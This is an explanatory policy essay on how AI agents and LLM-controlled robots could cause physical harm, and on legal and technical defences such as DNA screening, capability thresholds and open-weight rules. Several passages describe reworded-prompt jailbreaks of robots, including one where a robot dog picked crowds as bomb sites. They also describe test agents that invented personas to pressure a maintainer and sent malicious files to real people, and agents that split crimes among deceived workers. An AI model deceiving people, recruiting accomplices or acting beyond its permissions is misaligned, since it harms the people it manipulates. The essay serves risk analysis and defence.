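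### What a hired worker knows

Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) that an AI agent which hires people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving and moving objects. The agent could divide a crime into tasks that each look innocent and give each one to a different worker, who may not know what the task is for.

When someone carries out a crime for another person without knowing the facts that make it a crime, English law treats the planner as the main offender. But an AI system is not a legal person, so when an AI agent is the planner there may be nobody to convict. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* (2026) summarises Krook's review of 20 combinations of actor and scenario. He found clear criminal liability in one, where a user deliberately gets a model to commit a crime. In ten others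 liability depended on what the person knew or intended, and in nine there was none.

Deceived people have already carried out a chemical attack. In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank show, and prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against them. However, human recruiters had met the women in person and rehearsed with them, and someone had supplied the VX. An AI agent that hired two strangers online would still need a source of the poison.

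Dividing a plan among workers also adds people who might become suspicious. Suppose one worker who sees the whole plan has a 50% chance of reporting it. If the agent instead uses five workers who each have a 10% chance of reporting, the plan stays secret with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is only slightly better. If each has a 15% chance, the probability is 44%, which is worse than with one worker. Division therefore helps only if every piece looks far more innocent than the whole, and the pieces closest to the harm are the hardest to disguise.

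The other checks are ordinary commercial ones. An agent needs a funded account, which can usually be traced to a person or company. The site can also reject an advertisement or keep records for the police. These checks are weaker if the site accepts anonymous payment or doesn't read what it publishes.

### Persuasion for a pound

Someone who knows that a task is harmful will usually want a better reason to do it than $25, the median price that Mehta and Deshkumar found. A model's ability to give them one depends partly on how persuasive it is.

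*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for a position on British policy. Elite debaters, who had prepared and could win up to £1,000, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a conversation about something unrelated. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

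In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, and 341 had an unrelated conversation. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p, a difference of 14.7p (95% interval 11.3p to 18.1p). Claude got somewhat more people to give anything, and its donors gave about 13p more each.

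The models' advantage seems to come from volume. In the first two experiments they wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart. This would help a dishonest recruiter, whose story only has to be believed until the job is done.

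Donating part of a pound is very different from helping with an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that participants in earlier persuasion experiments had little to lose, and the same is true here. A person asked to hurt somebody has to overcome conscience and fear of prison, and may have to stay willing for weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of either Claude or the canvassers. They had also paid people to sit through the conversation, and a recruiter could not count on strangers to do that. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can outdo professionals at getting small favours from strangers in text, but it only weakly supports the claim that a model could recruit accomplices.

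In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot on the app Replika had encouraged him. The chatbot's role was more limited than recruitment. Help Net Security reports that the judge accepted that it had influenced a vulnerable man, but noted that he already intended to kill before he talked to it.

A model could make up for a low success rate by approaching a great many people, as fraudsters do with email. But people who refuse can also report the approach. If 1 person in 10,000 would agree and 1 in 1,000 would report it, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports is

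0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.001) ≈ 9%.

The reports help only if somebody acts on them and connects messages sent under different names. In AISI's hacking exercise, the agent invented several people to put pressure on a software maintainer, but it failed because he rejected its code. An agent in an AISI test also sent malicious files to real people, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). Both agents tried to trick people into a few clicks, which is a much smaller thing to ask of someone than taking part in violence.

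### Laboratories that take orders

Most people hired for errands could not do the skilled laboratory work at which many of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed, but companies sell this work as a service. At a contract research laboratory, scientists carry out experiments for customers. At an automated or "cloud" laboratory, customers send instructions as code, and machines carry out most of them while staff load materials and deal with faults. An agent can write and send this code as easily as a person can.

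Models have already directed legitimate experiments this way. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described in *Nature* a system called Coscientist, which they had built on GPT-4. It planned two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms, wrote the code for a robot that handles liquids, and corrected the code after an error. People moved the sample plates between machines but made none of the decisions. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project in which GPT-5 designed six rounds of experiments on making proteins without living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the project cut the cost of producing the protein by 40%. Staff still handled the chemicals and helped to improve the procedures.

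In both cases scientists chose a harmless goal and gave the model access to the equipment. The experiments therefore don't show that an agent could get a laboratory to accept a dangerous order. They do weaken the argument from tacit knowledge, because the machines supplied the manual skill. In the threat chain, such a laboratory could provide the equipment and raise the chance of success at the skill stage. The machines are best at routine operations such as measuring, mixing and heating, so a procedure that depends on experienced judgment would still need a technician.

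Someone must also accept the order, whether or not they know what it is for. Scientists at a contract laboratory are much better able to recognise a dangerous request than a courier is to recognise a suspicious parcel. A fully automated laboratory has fewer people to notice anything, so it depends more on formal screening, which can check who the customer is, what the experiment would produce and what will leave the building. Rules on dangerous pathogens and chemicals apply to these laboratories as to any others, but most countries appear to have no law specifically requiring such screening. Suppliers of custom DNA, who may receive an order for part of the same project, do their own screening.

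Checking what a remote laboratory ships may be the most useful safeguard against an unknown customer. Many scientists who use these laboratories only need data, so a laboratory could refuse to ship toxic or living products to unverified customers without inconveniencing most of them. An attacker could still use the data to learn which version of a design works and then make it elsewhere, but he would again need his own skill and equipment.

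Accidents are also possible. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on the safety of robots and similar systems, worry that an automated laboratory could make and release a hazardous compound, by mistake or on command. Nobody appears to have publicly reported such a case involving a language model.

### Robots that take instructions in words

A robot is the most literal substitute for a body. Some robots use a language model only to plan. The model turns an instruction such as "clean up the spill" into steps, and conventional software moves the motors. Others use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and produces the movements directly. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a model controls a robot by predicting movements, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of text.

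Robots controlled by language models can inherit chatbots' weaknesses. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez and American colleagues used only text prompts, without hacking any hardware, to get several robots to do hazardous things. The models refused directly malicious commands, such as an order to hit someone, but reworded requests got through. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places to leave an explosive device. In a 2024 study led by Alexander Robey, attacks on a self-driving model, a wheeled robot and a robot dog often had a 100% success rate. That study used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o generation, so its success rates may not apply to newer ones.

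In these experiments a person supplied the harmful goal, and someone would still have had to supply the explosive. Anyone who owns a drone can already steer it into a crowd without a language model, so a model adds the most risk when it lets one person direct many machines or lets a machine keep operating without a pilot.

Ordinary misjudgement may be a more common danger than malice. Barez points out that pouring boiling water is the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a filter that checks only the command cannot determine whether the action is safe. He wants safeguards that work even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake.

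### Millions of robots, few good hands

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, RAND, 2025) considers what would happen if an adversary took over many robots at once. It warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving as bodies for hostile AI-enabled attackers. In its scenarios, a lone criminal uses robots to stalk a victim or, at worst, to cause a mass-casualty event, and an enemy state uses them to attack infrastructure across the country.

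The worst case that Vermeer and colleagues describe requires artificial general intelligence, robots that can move around freely and handle objects skilfully, enough computing power on board to run the model, and an attacker who gains control of the robots. The researchers note that experts disagree on when such AI might arrive, and they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

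The number of robots is also a poor measure of how many could act as general-purpose bodies. Vermeer and colleagues count cars, drones and household machines among their millions of robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, but most repeat fixed movements in one place. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. As Vermeer and colleagues say, a hacked vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. A hacked car, however, can kill someone even though it has no hands.

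Robots have improved faster at moving than at using their hands. In Beijing in 2026, a humanoid ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. A year earlier, the best robot had needed over two and a half hours. Barez adds that the 2026 robot had a mapped route, its own lane and a support crew. Alt and colleagues report that models trained on large collections of robot data still fail at unfamiliar handling tasks and perform worse with new objects and surroundings. Some newer models can do chores in kitchens and bedrooms they have never encountered. This is real progress, but tidying a bedroom is much easier than delicate laboratory work, and mistakes matter less.

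Robots are also harder to shut down. Alt and colleagues observe that shutting down a fleet may mean sending people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent connection would let the operator stop the robots remotely, but an attacker could also use it to break in. Vermeer and colleagues suggest installing software updates only while a robot is plugged into an authorised charging station, and keeping a separate encrypted channel through which a person can take control. They would also leave out abilities a robot doesn't need for its job, so that a successful attacker gains less.

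### Direct physical control

In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a June 2023 blog post, the security expert Bruce Schneier takes a position between those who think a system without a body is a minor danger and those who think the body hardly matters. He had signed that year's statement on extinction risk from AI, but explained that he did not expect AI to cause extinction. He did think catastrophic risk from AI and robotics deserved concern, because these systems "affect the world in a direct, physical manner" and are vulnerable to class breaks, which are flaws that let an attacker defeat every system of the same kind at once.

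A flaw shared by many robots makes it more likely that all of them are hijacked together, even if the expected number of hijackings stays the same. If each of 1,000 robots has an independent 1% chance of being hijacked in a year, the expected number is ten, and the chance of losing all 1,000 is practically zero. If they instead share a single flaw that an attacker has a 1% chance of finding, and that flaw exposes every robot, the expected number is still ten, but the chance of losing all 1,000 is 1%. Emergency services may not be able to cope with that many hijacked robots, even if they could handle ten.

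Schneier's argument doesn't depend on robots being clever or looking human. In a passage his post quotes from his 2018 book, he writes that most of the risks of driverless cars already exist in internet-connected cars with human drivers. The argument fits the record of attacks on industrial controllers, where an attacker needs computer-controlled machinery but not a robot. It fits the advice route less well. A model that helps someone make a pathogen controls no machinery, yet the pathogen could do more damage than a fleet of cars. The argument partly applies to hired people, since an agent can direct their work but cannot take control of them all through one flaw.

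Most chatbots and agents in use today still have no body, and an agent does not gain one by paying someone to deliver beer. But some deployed language models control robots and laboratory equipment, so "no physical embodiment" is no longer true of language models in general. Whether a model has a body depends on what it is connected to. The robots in Robey's 2024 study ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, models that millions of people knew only through a chat window. A developer can say that its chatbot has no body, but a customer can connect the same model to a machine.

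## Whether law and safety rules should treat models like weapons

The treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons mostly control materials and what people may use them for. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a vaccine laboratory may keep a virus that an army may not stockpile. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a similar test of purpose and, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, has inspectors, who visit chemical plants. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors keep track of uranium and plutonium. None of these treaties bans textbooks, but all of them forbid states to help others get the weapons, and that help can include advice.

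American rules on dangerous biology also concern what people hold or do in laboratories. The Congressional Research Service found that no single federal law enforces biosafety and biosecurity beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold certain pathogens and toxins, according to Legis1 (2026), a site that covers Congress. In July 2026 the government barred federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which includes experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. Researchers who break the rule can lose eligibility for federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). A language model is neither a pathogen nor an experiment, so the closest legal precedents are about information.

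### A magazine article about the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out.

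In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build one in a basement by following the article, but he thought it might let a medium-sized nation develop one faster. This was an argument about uplift, and a small increase in speed seemed enough to justify censorship because the weapon was so destructive.

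About six months later, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November. No higher court decided whether the order had been lawful. The case shows how hard it is to keep a design secret once several people can work it out independently. There is no sign that the article led any country to build a hydrogen bomb, which fits the evidence that material is the main obstacle to nuclear weapons.

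In 1999, Congress passed a narrowed version of the 1995 bomb-instructions proposal. That version remains law as section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code. The section makes it a crime to teach or distribute instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a federal crime of violence, or to give them to a particular person while knowing that he plans such a crime. Someone who posts the same instructions for curious readers, without that intent, does not break this law.

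Intent matters in civil cases too. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended the book to help criminals.

### An answer to one person's question

A chatbot's reply is hard to classify as published information. Unlike a manual, which gives every reader the same text, a model can adapt its advice to one user's equipment and problems, much as a consultant does.

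American rules on military exports already treat helping someone build a weapon differently from publishing information about weapons. An American generally needs the government's permission to help a foreigner design or build a weapon, even if he shares only public information, but he usually needs no permission to publish the same information. The rules differ because selecting facts and applying them to someone's problem is a service with a value of its own. This reasoning also weakens a defence AI companies have used, that a chatbot only repeated public information.

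Section 842(p) would still rarely apply to an AI company, because the company doesn't intend the crime and usually knows nothing about the user's plans. The model itself cannot be guilty either. The company would have a much weaker defense if employees read a conversation, understood that the user was planning an attack and let the model continue to help. Otherwise the law, which was written for people who share instructions, leaves a gap when software gives the advice.

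Published weights are even harder to classify. They contain no instructions a person can read, but anyone with suitable hardware can use them to generate instructions. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare restrictions on AI with the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software. The government imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

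In one of the encryption cases, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies less clearly to a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that no programmer can read. The encryption precedent is a good warning about restricting a useful technology too early, but it doesn't settle whether a government may stop a company from publishing weights.

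### The same help from two models

Applying each policy to the same two models makes the policies easier to compare. Suppose each model raises a novice's chance of completing a biological attack from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 (these figures are invented). One is a closed model, which runs only on its developer's computers, and the other is an open-weight model.

Even when an open-weight model and a closed model give the same help with a weapon, only the closed model's developer can monitor users, improve the filters and ban accounts. Chan and colleagues argue that the decision about access matters more than any other safeguard, because none of these measures can be enforced once the weights are public. Researchers have removed safeguards from open-weight models by training them further.

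Leaving dangerous material out of the training data also gives only partial protection. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, but other researchers restored some of the missing ability with additional training. Some methods make such retraining harder, but informed attackers have partly defeated them.

Chan and colleagues also cite a survey of specialised AI tools for biology. Of the tools rated potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, and the survey found no link between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was. Developers often seem to publish by habit, without first assessing the danger.

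### Controlling models as states control weapon materials

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in detail for nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, but they expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that could give one of them dominance.

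Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls on chips, model weights and access to models. Governments would treat advanced chips much like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, officials would track every high-end chip, and a chip could shut itself down if it detected that it was in a forbidden country. Companies would guard their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think it's practical to keep out the best state spies as well, partly because American AI companies would lose many of their foreign researchers. Companies would also filter requests and check the identity of customers who wanted help with sensitive biology.

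Controlling chips is less effective than controlling uranium, because only training a model takes a vast number of chips, and an attacker can rent the few needed to run a copy. Tracking chips could delay a hostile group that wanted to train its own model, but it would do little to stop a novice who downloads one.

For the closed model in the example, controlling access could work well. If filters and identity checks denied its help to 90% of attackers, the average chance of success would be

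0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 in 10,000.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that some systems have resisted tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that refusals are brittle is therefore less convincing when a company also uses filters and identity checks, although a patient attacker needs to succeed only once.

Nonproliferation can only work for open-weight models before they are released. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model that is as capable as an expert virologist. Open-weight models have already outscored expert virologists on one written test, but that is weak evidence of laboratory skill, so an agreement would need a more demanding definition of expert capability. It could apply only to future models, because nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

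Getting states to agree would be difficult. Hatz describes the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one study she reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might see a ban on open-weight models the same way. Its AI industry relies more on open models, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hendrycks and colleagues argue, however, that rivals have cooperated on dangerous materials out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, the United States paid to secure nuclear and chemical weapons in Russia.

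Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such controls could stay limited. They think competitors can match the leading models within months, so a government determined to stop such models from spreading would have to require licences for new releases and restrict even paid access. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say where they would stop. Hendrycks and colleagues give a partial answer by rejecting licences for AI developers, because good safeguards change too quickly. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

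This presumption is much stricter than section 842(p), which requires knowledge or intent. It would give companies a strong reason to improve their safeguards, but it would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, who cannot fix a problem after release. Some of them might decide not to publish their models.

### Defending the physical steps

Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience. In biology, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. If such measures stopped half of all attempts, the chance of success in the example would fall from 4 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, whether the attacker had used the closed model or the open one. The measures would also halve the risk from someone who used no model.

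Kapoor and Narayanan take much of their evidence from computer security. The internet let malicious programs spread by themselves, and teenagers brought down major shopping sites. Companies responded by improving their software, paying people to report flaws and distributing fixes faster, and governments did not restrict computers. For years before language models, automated tools had also been finding flaws at a scale no human could match. These tools were free to everyone, and defenders often used them more effectively than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems.

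But computer security improved partly because attacks were frequent and most were survivable. A contagious pathogen might kill a great many people in the first successful attack, and developing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing a program. Defenders also don't always use the tools they have, as the water utilities with default passwords show.

Different weapons also need different defences. DNA screening can't stop someone from using a stolen radioactive source or a toxic industrial chemical. A government worried by the radiological uplift that Gupta and colleagues found should look first at how hospitals and companies guard their radioactive sources.

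The two camps are closer than their language suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say nonproliferation is not a permanent solution but gives governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and regard export controls on chips as a modest step. The two camps mainly disagree about how much time controls can provide and how much they would restrict freedom.

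### Screening orders for DNA

A laboratory can order a particular piece of DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which makes and ships the molecule. Screening means that the company compares the order with known dangerous sequences and checks the customer before shipping. Chan and colleagues consider DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

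Many suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. He has a commercial interest in a law that would impose the same costs on his competitors, but he could still be right about the incentive.

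*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders, 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests, and attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. The third target matters because an attacker who knows which suppliers do not screen can avoid screening entirely. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who had to choose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9).

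Screening is also imperfect, because most systems flag sequences that resemble known hazards, and AI can help design sequences that resemble them less. Chan and colleagues report that after researchers privately disclosed one such weakness, improved screening tools detected substantially more of the redesigned sequences. Suppliers will probably have to keep updating their systems as design tools improve.

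### American screening law in November 2026

The United States has no law that requires every DNA supplier to screen. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, published in 2026, traces official guidance back to a voluntary document from 2010. In 2024 the White House required researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screened, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR).

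In May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking in a letter whether one existed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI had joined scientists in June in an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Their support is useful, though the costs of screening would fall mainly on another industry.

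The White House finally issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the lab, from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. Suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New synthesizers must not run any job that an approved system has not authorised, except during limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

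A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties make the policy much stronger than voluntary compliance. But they apply only to those who receive federal money, so a privately funded laboratory or an individual can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. A future president could also change the policy.

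Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese site ScienceNet, welcomed the policy but pointed out other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States and leaves out synthesizers already in use. Drew Endy was unsure whether NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt hoped suppliers would start screening all their customers, because that would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to get dangerous DNA.

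Congress could close the largest gap. The Senate bill S. 3741 would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, has similar aims. NTI wants Congress to combine the bills and apply the rules to every supplier, whoever its customers are. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026. California is considering its own bill, but Gammack warns that rules that vary by state would be easy to get around.

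American law would still cover only part of the market. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards anyway to keep selling to American customers. That would help with large exporters, but not with suppliers that have no American customers.

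The cost of screening seems modest. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a UK analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for each £1 spent on screening. Any such estimate depends heavily on the assumed chance of an attack, which nobody knows well. If the true chance were a quarter of the assumed one, the estimated benefit would fall to about 88p for each £1 spent, less than the cost of screening.

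### Safeguards that depend on ability

Capability thresholds avoid the question of whether a model is a weapon, because they tie safeguards to what tests show the model can do. Gupta and colleagues compared the frameworks of several large developers and found that they use largely the same criteria. To meet them, a model must teach a non-expert at an expert's level, make a real difference, and give help that reliably leads to a weapon the user can produce and deploy.

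Companies have applied their thresholds without proof that a model met all these conditions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. Two months later OpenAI also took a precaution, treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. Waiting for firm evidence of uplift would have been a poor rule, because the laboratory trials could rule out so little.

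In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A model can therefore be dangerous when a capable group uses it and still be below a company's highest threshold.

Thresholds can also miss risks outside their categories. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no "High" level for radiological weapons, the only domain in which Gupta and colleagues found material uplift. They tested another company's model, so their result doesn't show that OpenAI's models provide similar uplift, but it is a good reason to check.

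A threshold could require the closed model in the example to have the filters and identity checks that lower the chance of success to 1.3 in 10,000. For the open-weight model, a threshold helps only if crossing it stops the release. A safeguard that users can remove should not count as meeting the requirement. A developer that uses only existing open-weight models as its baseline, as Reflection AI did with Beam, could stay below a threshold while the total risk kept growing.

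Voluntary thresholds have the same incentive problem as voluntary DNA screening. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause is understandable, since a company's own safeguards cannot prevent harm from a competitor's model, but it lets the least careful developer influence other developers' standards.

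The European Union uses legal pressure to promote a similar system. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models agree to assess CBRN risk, decide what level is acceptable and apply safeguards. They must consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or significantly increases the harm attackers could do. These roughly correspond to the probability and severity of an attack. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act is binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it manages these risks. The Act exempts open-source models from some rules, but developers of the most capable ones still have this duty.

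American developers have also asked for some outside supervision. According to another Legis1 (2026) article, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that companies test models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Hendrycks and colleagues give a practical reason for government testing: much of the knowledge needed to judge a weapons plan is classified.

### What the rules cost scientists and publishers

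Filters block many legitimate requests because legitimate researchers far outnumber attackers. Suppose biologists send a million legitimate requests about dangerous pathogens and attackers send 100. A filter that blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and 1% of the biologists' would stop 95 malicious requests and 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of the blocked requests would come from attackers.

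Identity checks can reduce this problem by giving verified virologists fuller access. They work less well for students, independent researchers and scientists in countries that a company does not serve. Someone studying a local outbreak in such a country may have a better reason to ask about a virus than a verified customer elsewhere. DNA screening causes similar problems, though it affects far fewer people than a filter on a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

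A ban on publishing model weights would affect people who have no interest in biology. Open-weight models let researchers study how a model works, change it and run it on confidential data without sending the data to a company. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a restriction needs stronger justification when it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people other than the wrongdoer or bypasses normal lawmaking. A broad ban on open-weight models would do at least the first two. That is a strong reason to keep any ban narrow, but not to wait for an attack before imposing one, because the weights would already be public by then.

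### Which rules can work together

Most of these measures can work together because they serve different purposes. A threshold determines when a model needs stronger controls, access restrictions limit who can use it, and DNA screening protects against people who get help anyway. If the measures work independently, combining the invented figures from earlier gives these chances of success per 10,000 attempts.

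| Measures in place | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Filters and identity checks | 1.3 | 4 |
| DNA screening that stops half of attempts | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 0.65 | 2 |

If a closed model and an open-weight model are both available, attackers whom the closed model refuses can switch to the open one. The closed model's safeguards then protect only against people who don't know about the alternative or can't use it. This is the best argument for including open-weight models in any system of thresholds.

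The benefit of banning release depends on the other defences. Without DNA screening, keeping the open-weight model private would lower the chance of success from 4 to 1.3 in 10,000, a reduction of 2.7. If screening stopped 95% of attempts, the same ban would lower it from 0.2 to 0.065 in 10,000, a reduction of 0.135. Good physical defences therefore make severe restrictions on models less necessary, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, but the case for a narrow restriction is much stronger while those defences are weak.

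Defenders need capable models to find flaws in their own systems, so a rule that kept all advanced models from the public could leave a small water utility less protected. Restricting only abilities related to biological weapons would hurt defenders less, but developers can't yet reliably remove those abilities from published weights without losing others. Until they can, giving verified defenders access to closed models is a reasonable compromise.

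Timing may be the hardest part. If a closed model crossed a dangerous threshold in November 2026 and open-weight models matched it four months later, the new American screening policy would still be about seven months from taking full effect. Delaying publication of the weights could cover that period. The delay would have to be longer if governments had not yet started on the defences, since the White House took 18 months just to replace the last screening framework.
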